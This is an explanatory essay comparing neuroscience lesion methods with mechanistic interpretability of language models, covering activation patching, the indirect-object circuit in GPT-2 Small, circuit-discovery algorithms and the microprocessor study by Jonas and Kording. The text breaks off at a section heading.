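# What neuroscience teaches about explaining neural networks one task at a time

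## How brain scientists and AI researchers link parts to tasks

Brains and neural networks have too many entangled parts for anyone to see at a glance what each one does, so neuroscientists and AI researchers often start by picking a task. A neuroscientist trains an animal to tell two sounds apart, silences a patch of its brain and checks whether it still can. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. A researcher in this field gives a language model a few hundred similar sentences to complete, disables some of its parts and checks whether the completions get worse. If performance falls, both researchers conclude that what they disabled contributes to the task. Neuroscientists have reasoned this way since the 19th century and know many of the ways it can mislead. Interpretability researchers apply the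 same reasoning to systems they can record completely and alter at will, so those problems may not all carry over.

### Lesions and silencing in brains

A lesion is lasting damage to part of a brain. In the 19th century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke traced particular language impairments to damage in particular places. The most famous case of the 20th century is H.M., a patient who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed part of the medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied H.M. and inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) describe the general method as inferring a function from a dysfunction. They see its main strength as the causal link between damage and deficit, but they call it only quasi-experimental because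 a patient may have had small unnoticed strokes before the lesion and because the brain adapts after it.

Researchers can choose which part of a laboratory animal's brain to damage. They can also avoid lasting damage through transient inactivation, which silences part of the brain for a short time. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) reviews how researchers have used these methods on auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface most involved in hearing. Drugs that strengthen inhibition act within minutes, and their effects can last for days. Cooling takes several minutes to work, and neurons may need up to an hour to recover their normal firing. Optogenetics, in which researchers genetically modify neurons to produce light-sensitive proteins, gives control within milliseconds. None of these methods silences an area with a sharp boundary. Silencing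 that spreads into neighboring tissue exaggerates the deficit, and if part of the target stays active, the animal may still manage the task.

A part is necessary for a task if removing it harms performance, and sufficient if it supports the task with the rest removed. Lesions and inactivation test necessity. Nobody can remove the rest of a living brain, so neuroscientists use "sufficiency" for a weaker test, in which they stimulate a region and see whether behavior follows. In one experiment that Slonina and colleagues cite, a monkey sorted sounds into categories. Stimulating cells in one area of its auditory cortex pushed its judgments toward the category that matched the frequency those cells responded to most strongly, but stimulating a nearby area did not.

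The result of such an experiment depends heavily on the task. Rats and monkeys with damaged auditory cortex have great difficulty telling a rising tone from a falling one when both sweep through exactly the same frequencies, but only mild difficulty when the two sweeps partly overlap. Slonina and colleagues explain that in the easier version, the animal can use the first and last frequencies to tell the tones apart without working out the direction. A researcher who used only that version would have concluded that the cortex matters little for hearing direction. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* makes the general point that finding a behavior independent of a brain area shows only that the area is dispensable under a defined set of conditions.

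### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the work on circuits in language models concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers so far have added.

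Two kinds of component read from the stream and write to it. An attention head moves information between tokens. It "attends" to earlier tokens by assigning each one a weight, then reads from the streams of the tokens with high weights and adds the result to the current token's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

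GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Researchers who want to take a model apart like it largely because it is tiny by current standards. They treat it as a graph in which the nodes are components and an edge joins two components when the output of the earlier one feeds into the later one. A circuit is a small set of these nodes and edges that, according to the researcher, produces the network's behavior on a task.

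The most studied task of this kind uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A competent reader continues with "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They usually measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

### Ablation and activation patching

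Ablation is the counterpart of inactivation. The researcher replaces a component's output with something that lacks the information the task requires, then lets the rest of the network run. Zero ablation uses zeros, which is simple but crude because later components may depend on the output having roughly its usual size. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs, which removes what varies across that set and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other input, so the replacement is at least a value the component really produces.

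Activation patching builds on the same replacement but lets the researcher control exactly what changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three runs of the network it takes. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence about Mary and John, and the researcher saves every component's output. In the corrupt run, the model processes a sentence in which the signal of interest is missing or reversed, such as the same sentence with Mary as the giver, where the right answer is "John". In the patch run, the researcher runs the model again on one of the two sentences but overwrites a chosen component's output with the value saved from the other.

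Noising, which is the same operation as resample ablation, copies a corrupt value into the clean sentence. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the component was necessary. Denoising copies a clean value into the corrupt sentence. If the preference for "Mary" returns, that value was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose a late component works only when two earlier ones, A and B, both deliver the right signal. Noising A breaks the behavior, but denoising A does nothing, because B is still corrupt. If either A or B is enough, noising A does nothing, because B still works, while denoising A restores the behavior. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss parts that matter. Even when denoising a late component restores the behavior, that component may not do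 the job alone, because its clean value already depends on the clean components before it.

The choice of corrupt sentence also determines which part of the task a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence, shown below with the names from the running example (Mary, John, then John again as the giver).

| Change to the sentence | Names in order | What patching then traces |
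|---|---|---|
| New names, same structure | Alice, Bob, Bob | Where the model holds the names |
| A different giver | Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| The two names exchanged throughout | John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| A giver from outside the pair | Mary, John, Alice | The fact that a name occurs twice |
| Three new names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

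A head that detects whether any name occurs twice would show up in the last two rows but not in the first. The experiment finds only components that respond to the difference between the two sentences, so it misses any component that handles what they have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

### The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified the IOI circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56. The researchers then worked backward from the output, using a variant of patching that changes a head's effect on selected later components but not its other effects.

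Wang and colleagues found that the heads carry out a procedure a person could follow: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In the running example, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") at the final word, "to", pick up this signal and steer the next group, the name mover heads, away from "John". The name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the researchers simulated what each name mover would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

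The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and is more complicated than the three-step procedure. Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Backup name mover heads take over when the researcher knocks out the regular ones, an instance of self-repair. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running, so their account covers only the attention heads.

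The researchers tested the circuit in several ways. With every other head mean-ablated, it came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which they reported as 87 percent of the performance. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that a name occurs twice. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model. The two still behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left them as much as 3.09 apart. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model can use. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model but diverged from it more clearly under random removals, so matching the model's performance is weak evidence that a circuit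 is complete.

A successful prediction is probably the most persuasive test to an outsider. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4 percent. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

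### Finding a circuit step by step

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that this and several similar projects had followed much the same workflow, and they automated its most laborious part with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Researchers have since developed newer algorithms and still test them on IOI in GPT-2, as in *S^3martCirc* (2026). The workflow has four steps, and the researcher's idea of the task shapes each one.

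The researcher has to choose a behavior, a dataset and a metric, because a network has no list of its tasks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, call a task a "human-defined concept" that researchers never specify formally and instead represent by a dataset. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) breaks a task into a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. For IOI, the prompts all have two people and a gift, the rule is "the person who is not giving", and the measure is the logit difference. The measure matters as much as the sentences. Logit difference ignores components that raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally. With the probability of "Mary" as the measure, components that only make names more likely would count as part of the task. At this stage the researcher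 also decides how finely to divide the network, for example into whole heads and MLP blocks or into single neurons.

ACDC scores the connections, or edges, between a network's components, starting from the output and working backward. At each component, it takes one incoming edge at a time, replaces what the edge carries with its value on a corrupt prompt, and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a preset threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Conmy and colleagues tried this on a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Running the network once for every edge is slow, so many later methods estimate the effects of all edges together from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside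 the network.

The scores depend on the corrupt or contrasting prompts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) changed only the contrasting prompts in a toxicity task on the model Gemma-2-2B. With ordinary web text as the contrast, the new circuit and the original shared only 7 percent of their combined edges, although steering the model with either circuit had similar effects. In a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the method failed completely when the contrasting prompts lacked the multiple-choice format of the targets. Details irrelevant to the task can also matter. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) obtained different IOI circuits from a gradient-based method by changing only the names in the sentences.

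In the usual procedure, as Rai and colleagues describe it, researchers average each edge's score over all the examples, rank the edges, and keep the smallest top-ranked group that preserves enough of the model's performance, generally at least 80 percent. By averaging, they assume that the sentences they put under one label also belong together inside the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts a separate circuit for each prompt and keeps the components that recur in a chosen share of the circuits, which at least shows how much the circuits overlap across prompts.

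**Test the result.** The standard test is faithfulness, the share of the full network's performance that remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Rai and colleagues use this formula:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", with everything ablated. Suppose the average logit difference on a set of IOI sentences is 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the circuit. Then f = (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 percent of what the model adds to the baseline. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can fall outside this range, for instance when a circuit omits the negative heads and so outperforms the full model.

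The same circuit can get a different score depending on the formula and the kind of ablation. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline, so by their measure a circuit at 2.5 in a model at 3.0 has 83 percent of the model's performance. If another kind of ablation left the empty circuit at 1.5 and the other two values unchanged, f would drop to 0.67. In real networks the circuit's value tends to change as well, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often produce significantly different scores. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing discovery methods, criticizes researchers for often defining faithfulness ad hoc. It scores circuits at several sizes and separates two aims that a single number does not distinguish: finding a circuit that performs the task well and finding one that behaves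 like the full model, including its mistakes.

Whatever the formula, the test sentences come from the same templates as the sentences used to find the circuit, so an f of 0.8 describes only prompts of that kind. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching in general supports no conclusions about how the model behaves on other prompts.

There are three competing views about what follows from the similarity between the two practices. One is that the methods of neuroscience can yield orderly results without explaining how a system works. This view draws on an experiment that applied those methods to a microprocessor. The behavior-first view is that researchers must break a behavior into its component processes before they can understand the parts that produce it. The parts-first view is that they should describe the parts and connections first and build up to behavior, which is far more practical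 in an artificial network than in a brain. The disagreement is about four questions: whether removing a part reveals what it does, whether one task has one mechanism, whether a task's circuit is specific to that task, and whether narrow test tasks show how a system ordinarily works.

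## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Before neuroscientists tested whether orderly results may explain very little, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik raised the same worry in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with their usual methods. The radio had about a hundred parts, roughly as many as there are molecules in one of the signaling pathways that biologists study. The biologists buy many identical working radios and remove parts one at a time. One of them finds that removing a certain wire stops the music, because the wire connects a long, extendable metal object to the rest of the radio. They name this object the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds that the radio also needs a graphite object, and that it can play without the metal one. The two camps argue until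 someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio requires. Both objects are antennas, for different wavebands, as an engineer would presumably have recognized.

All these findings are correct, and they would help the biologists replace a burned-out part. However, they would not help them fix a radio whose parts were intact but badly tuned, because that fault would not show in the parts' appearance or connections. Lazebnik blamed the biologists' language. They draw arrows between named parts, whereas engineers use standard diagrams with quantities, which let them calculate what a device will do.

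### The chip and the known answer

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real experiment in the same spirit. Neuroscientists were recording from more and more neurons, but they could not check whether their methods of analysis led to the right answer, because nobody knew the right answer for any brain. Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes the problem as circular, since researchers cannot test the algorithms without the data and cannot tell whether the data will be useful without tested algorithms. A microprocessor avoided this problem because people had designed it and understood it completely.

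The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of Atari's video game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny electrical switches. The group's simulator reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording therefore had both the complete wiring diagram and the complete recordings that neuroscientists want but do not have.

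Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like, since electrical engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. The chip then executes the instruction, for example by adding the numbers held in two registers, which are small stores of one byte each, and saving the result. Then it fetches the next instruction. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, each of which adds two binary digits and passes on a carry, as in column addition. Each adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. They wanted to see whether standard methods would lead a researcher toward this hierarchy.

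For the chip's "behaviors" they used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and simulated ten seconds of each.

### Breaking one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing a game's first frame. Lesioning any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game. Lesioning any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. A further 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

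A neuroscientist who interpreted this result as if it came from a brain might well conclude that the 186 transistors were specialized, some of them for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading". The chip has no parts for particular games. A game is a list of instructions in memory, and the transistors carry out small operations that any program can use.

Suppose that Donkey Kong, while starting up, adds two numbers that produce a carry in one particular column, and that the other games never do so. Breaking a transistor that handles this carry would then stop only Donkey Kong, creating the illusion that the transistor is specific to that game. In fact, the transistor only helps to carry a one, and it would do the same in any other program that needed that carry.

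The label therefore depends on which games the researcher tries. With Donkey Kong as the only game, at least 1,560 transistors would have counted as Donkey Kong transistors, because losing any one of them stops all three games. Testing the other two games cut the number to at most 186, and a fourth game could lower it further but not raise it. Likewise, some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing may carry out instructions that none of the three games uses while starting. Researchers who use a single task to find a circuit in a language model have the same problem. Lesions can show them which parts the task needs, but they cannot tell which of those parts also serve other tasks until they test other tasks.

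The kind of lesion may also have mattered. A transistor stuck on sends a false signal whenever it should be off. Like zero ablation in a language model, this inserts a fixed value regardless of what the rest of the system is doing, so some of the failures may have come more from the false signal than from the loss of the transistor's normal function.

### Wiring and recordings

In earlier work, Jonas and Kording had taken an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections and applied it to the part of the chip that contains three of its registers. The algorithm put into separate groups the transistors that store information between clock ticks, those that mostly invert a signal, and those that control the registers' access to a shared set of wires. These groups reflect real differences in how the transistors are used, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and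 the grouping did not show how the processor works. The wiring diagram was still indispensable, because the simulator could not have been built without it.

They next treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron's "spike" and plotted tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus, in this case the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single peak at one brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five examples they displayed had any direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, although the same tuning in a visual area of the brain would suggest cells that detect brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the chip's other work changed as the game moved through different stages.

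Pairs of transistors had almost uncorrelated activity, yet a model that treated transistors as independent was bad at predicting the activity of 64 of them together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in groups of neurons and taken it as a clue to how the neurons interact. The average activity of whole regions of the chip also resembled brain recordings, with rhythms that differed between regions. On the chip, these rhythms are side effects of the computation and play no part in it.

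Granger causality did somewhat better. This method looks for influence between two regions by comparing two predictions of region Y's activity, one based on Y's own past and one that also includes the past of region X. If X's past improves the prediction, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y, although the test establishes only that X helps to predict Y. Jonas and Kording applied it to the averaged activity of five regions whose functions they knew. It correctly suggested that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, though these work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers during Pitfall. A researcher who didn't already know how the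 chip worked could not have told the correct results from the errors, and even a complete set of correct results would not have shown what the regions compute.

The last method, dimensionality reduction, describes the activity of many units as a mixture of a few patterns. Jonas and Kording applied it to all 3,510 transistors at once, using a version called non-negative matrix factorization. It starts from a table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and searches for two smaller tables with no negative entries, W and H, whose product WH is as close to X as possible. The entries of W measure how strongly each transistor takes part in each pattern, and those of H measure how active each pattern is over time. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals of known purpose.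 Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

These findings are correct, and the signals are real and important. But the researchers could name the patterns only by comparing them with a list of known signals, and nothing in the six patterns indicated that the chip fetches instructions, decodes them or adds. Jonas and Kording suggest some reasons for this. The chip was only starting games, so the recordings missed much of what it can do. The method also combines patterns by simple addition, whereas transistors interact in more complicated ways, and it cannot represent a hierarchy.

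### The authors' diagnosis

Jonas and Kording leave open the possibility that experiments could explain the chip. They think the lesions would have been more meaningful if each behavior had required only one kind of computation, for instance if the processor had repeated the same arithmetic operation at every step. They add that researchers could learn far more from lesion studies if they could also control exactly which code the processor was running at each moment.

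Suppose the chip ran a program that did nothing but add. Lesions to the adder would stop it, but so would lesions to the clock and the decoder, because every program needs those. The researcher would have to compare it with a second program that was identical except for the addition. Transistors whose lesions stopped only the first program would then be good candidates for the adder. Activation patching uses the same logic, with clean and corrupt sentences that differ in one chosen respect.

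Jonas and Kording could have run custom programs in the simulator, but they chose not to because neuroscientists cannot do the equivalent with an animal, whose simplest behaviors still involve attention, perception and movement. Interpretability researchers can write any prompt and change a single name in it, so in this respect their experiments are easier than the one on the chip.

How much a researcher can do with this freedom depends on knowing which operations to look for. Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors contain them, and they list better theories first among the things that would obviously have helped. On the behavior-first view, that knowledge has to come from studying the behavior. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* (2021) took up the challenge in a small biological system where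 a theory was available, the circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly's head is pointing. The author worked out the effective wiring, then calculated connection strengths that would let it function as a ring attractor, a loop of cells in which the position of a single bump of activity represents a direction. The resulting circuit behaved like the fly's. The theory gave the author a specific mechanism to test the wiring against, which Jonas and Kording's methods did not provide.

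### Objections and replies

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some people in the audience said they had had the same idea years before, and others said he was taking the analogy much too far and attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports these reactions along with the views of several neuroscientists.

One weakness is that nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and the hardware for a player's input had not been reconstructed yet. Jonas and Kording reply that a player would have added only a joystick and a few switches, and they compare this to the simple reaching tasks that dominate research on movement. That is a fair answer about the inputs, but the lesion study still recorded only whether a first frame appeared. Tyler Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*,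 points out that damage to a brain is more likely to alter behavior subtly than to stop it. In an experiment Benster describes, Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. After losing one area that seemed important for swimming, the fish swam more often. A test that records only whether a behavior occurs would miss such effects, and on the chip it would not distinguish a transistor whose loss garbles the picture from one whose loss changes nothing.

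The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison with a chip was "provocative, but misleading". Brains have a lot of redundancy, so other circuits can step in when one fails. Evolution shaped them over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Jonas and Kording accept that generalizing from processors to brains requires care, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neurons, it always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and researchers can manipulate all of it. If a method fails on the simpler system, we need a special reason to expect it to succeed on the harder one. Redundancy is a poor reason, at least for lesion studies, because if another circuit takes over, researchers can't tell from the lesion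 what the lost part did.

Sejnowski's other point seems to me to need a different answer, because it concerns the Donkey Kong transistor itself.

A microprocessor's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in a brain, Sejnowski says, "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections themselves. Running Donkey Kong does not change the transistors of a 6502, so none of them can be specialized for that game. A brain or a trained neural network stores what it has learned in its connections, and some of its parts could in principle serve a single task. The chip experiment therefore shows that lesions can suggest specialized parts where there are none, but not that such parts are absent from brains or language models.

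Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they also left out newer methods, which might add some insight. They chose "classic" techniques that graduate students learn. Benster points out that they also omitted a method neuroscientists could already use, which is to stimulate a small group of parts directly and watch how others respond. On a chip, a researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor to learn how it works, then try a handful together to identify the logic gates. The researcher could then feed inputs to a larger group and recognize an adder from its outputs. Combined with the wiring diagram, this might lead to the engineer's description. But the researcher would need to know which transistors to group together, and Benster concedes that nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether it has a comparable hierarchy.

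*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* criticizes the practice of lesioning one part at a time. Local damage can change activity throughout a network, even in distant parts with no direct connection to the damaged one, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. Lesioning every part in turn does not separate these remote effects from the local ones. The alternative is to lesion several parts together as well, which the study tried on a small artificial network that played an arcade game.

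Some of the findings were right. The clock signal is real, and so are two of the arrows from Granger causality. Whether this counts as success depends on what a method is expected to do. Jonas and Kording wanted the methods to recover the engineer's hierarchy, but a defender of neuroscience could fairly say that no single analysis is supposed to do that. Neuroscientists normally use one result to design the next experiment, whereas Jonas and Kording applied each method separately and did not follow up on the results. Jonas told Science News that similar experiments on brains are not useless, but that researchers need to be honest about what they will get out of them.

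A lesion study can correctly show that a function depends on a part without explaining how the system works. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers after hammer blows to various parts. All the computers with a faulty display have a damaged video card, so the neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but still does not know how the computer works. Jonas and Kording similarly say that destroying their console's entire graphics chip might reveal a rough division of labor, but they would not call that understanding. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees that researchers can assign functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

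Steve Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, was largely persuaded. In a blog post quoted in Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…* (2016), he judged most of the analyses either "downright misleading" or trivial in their results, and found them humbling for a neuroscientist, though not surprising for a chip designer. In another passage, quoted by Tim Cocks, Fleming recalls a warning from undergraduate psychology that if removing a part makes a radio whistle, it does not follow that the part was there to prevent whistling. Psychology students were thus already taught this caution, and the chip provided a case in which anyone could check it.

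### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes artificial networks as a better test bed than a microprocessor. They are as easy to record and alter as a simulated chip, but they have more in common with brains. Their units add up weighted inputs from many other units, work in parallel and acquire their abilities through training. Some tools would still be hard to test on them. For example, most artificial networks have no random noise, which rules out an easy test of methods that rely on noise shared between neurons.

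Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, which might look like a drawback. Lindsay considers it an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may credit a method with a discovery that they owe to their own knowledge. The match between the chip's activity patterns and its clock is open to this suspicion. In place of a known answer, Lindsay asks for a prediction that a further experiment can confirm, and distinguishes four grades of success:

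1. The method gives no result, or none that anyone can interpret.
2. The result offers some intuition but is too vague to act on.
3. The result is clear enough to guide a new experiment.
4. The new experiment confirms it.

Lindsay's example is a network that recognizes handwritten digits in images with different types of noise. If a form of dimensionality reduction separates the network's activity into patterns that reflect the digit and patterns that reflect the noise, the method reaches the third grade. It reaches the fourth if the network recognizes digits better when the researcher removes the noise patterns from its activity and lets it continue. By this standard, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small does well, since they used it to predict correctly that repeating the other name would cause errors. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks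 beforehand and report every outcome, including failures.

Neuroscientists have long assumed that a cell that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus matters for processing it. Lindsay cites several earlier studies of artificial networks in which such selectivity mattered much less than assumed and was sometimes even associated with worse performance. Lindsay's own team found units in an image-recognition network that fired only when certain objects were present. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, the team traced the flow of information and found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. Tuning can therefore be misleading in neural networks too, as it was with the microprocessor's brightness-tuned transistors.

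Lindsay also cites a 2019 study of representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by checking which inputs each treats as alike. In recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, the comparison was sensitive to features irrelevant to what the networks did. Analyzing how the networks' activity changed over time gave more consistent insight into the computation.

Lesioning a neural network has given a more encouraging result. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained one network both to sort images into 450 object types and to identify 1,700 celebrities by their faces, then disabled parts of it. The Transmitter reports that disabling some units harmed face recognition but not object recognition, and disabling others did the reverse. Damage to an early layer, which processes basic geometry, harmed both equally. The team then trained a network to categorize food as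 well, expecting no separation because nobody had found a specialized food area in the human visual cortex. Food processing also separated, and other teams have since found such areas in people.

A 6502 cannot have this sort of specialization, and the food result gave researchers something to look for in brains. But the evidence for it comes from a small set of tasks, as it did for the Donkey Kong transistors. A unit that matters for faces and not for objects might also matter for a third category that nobody has tried. When The Transmitter described the work, Dobs and colleagues had not yet tested a network trained on faces, cars and other objects together.

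## The case for analyzing behavior first

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) set out the behavior-first view in full in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, published the same year as the microprocessor study. They observe that neuroscientists can record and control neurons better than ever, yet often treat behavior as a hasty add-on to papers full of other techniques. They support using neural interventions to test what causes a behavior, but argue that understanding comes from breaking down the behavior itself, and that researchers should usually do this before looking for its neural basis.

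A behavior can be separated into component processes. In *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer uses running as an example. A runner moves their legs and arms, breathes, and has a beating heart, and neurons that track any of these will correlate with running. A researcher who wants to know what the spinal cord contributes has to decide beforehand which components matter. Experiments on cats, in a tradition going back to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, separated some of these components. A cat whose spinal cord no longer connects its hind legs to its brain can still walk and trot with those legs on a treadmill. The spinal cord can therefore produce the stepping, while balance and running over uneven ground depend on more of the nervous system.

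### Marr's three levels

The argument draws on David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices because the shop needs a total. At the algorithmic level, it represents the prices, perhaps as decimal numbers, and follows a procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying to the next column. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out the procedure.

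There are many procedures for addition, and many devices can carry out the same one, so we can't get the procedure directly from a description of the device. Marr thought it much easier to work out an algorithm from the problem a system solves than from its hardware, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. Krakauer and colleagues add that bats fly without feathers, and that someone who examined an ostrich feather in isolation would probably never suspect that flight exists. But once we know that a bird stays up by flapping its wings, we know what to ask about the feathers.

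Flocking is an example of a behavior whose rules can't be found by examining the parts alone. A computer simulation can reproduce a flock if each simulated bird follows a few simple rules, such as steering toward the average heading of its neighbors. Researchers proposed such rules after watching flocks, and dissecting a bird would not have suggested them.

### Control without understanding

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish knowing how to change a behavior from knowing how it works, a distinction that neuroscientists tend to blur. In their example, a child cannot play chess because the pieces are too heavy to lift. Lighter pieces solve the problem, so the weight was the cause, but nobody has learned anything about chess. Krakauer and colleagues also suggest that understanding a behavior means knowing the rules one would have to give a robot to perform it. A researcher may know which neurons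 are necessary and sufficient for the behavior and still be far from knowing those rules.

Parkinson's disease is a medical example of the same gap. Patients move slowly because cells that produce dopamine have died, and drugs that raise dopamine partly restore their speed for a time. This is good causal evidence, but it doesn't explain why a lack of dopamine slows people down. Patients might, for instance, slow down because they would miss their target at a normal speed. Krakauer and two colleagues tested this in a behavioral experiment with patients and concluded that they had instead lost an unconscious motivation to move fast. Other researchers then designed similar experiments for mice. They found cells whose activity followed the vigor of a movement, and movements became less vigorous when they silenced those cells with light. The human experiment had supplied the interpretation for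 this otherwise ordinary intervention. Krakauer admits to Rutt that the example is "a little bit self-serving".

Krakauer and colleagues think that the wording of neuroscience papers often hides the gap. Suppose an experiment shows that silencing a circuit stops a behavior. Researchers then write that the circuit "is involved in" the behavior, or that it "underlies", "mediates", "regulates" or "encodes" it. These filler verbs sound like an explanation, but they only restate the causal result when researchers should be describing what the circuit does.

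The same test works on descriptions of language models. Saying that a head "is involved in indirect object identification" only restates the finding that ablating it lowers the logit difference. The claim that the head copies the name it attends to describes an operation, and it could be false. Wang and colleagues tested a claim like this by checking what their name mover heads copy.

### Barn owls, gerbils and mirror neurons

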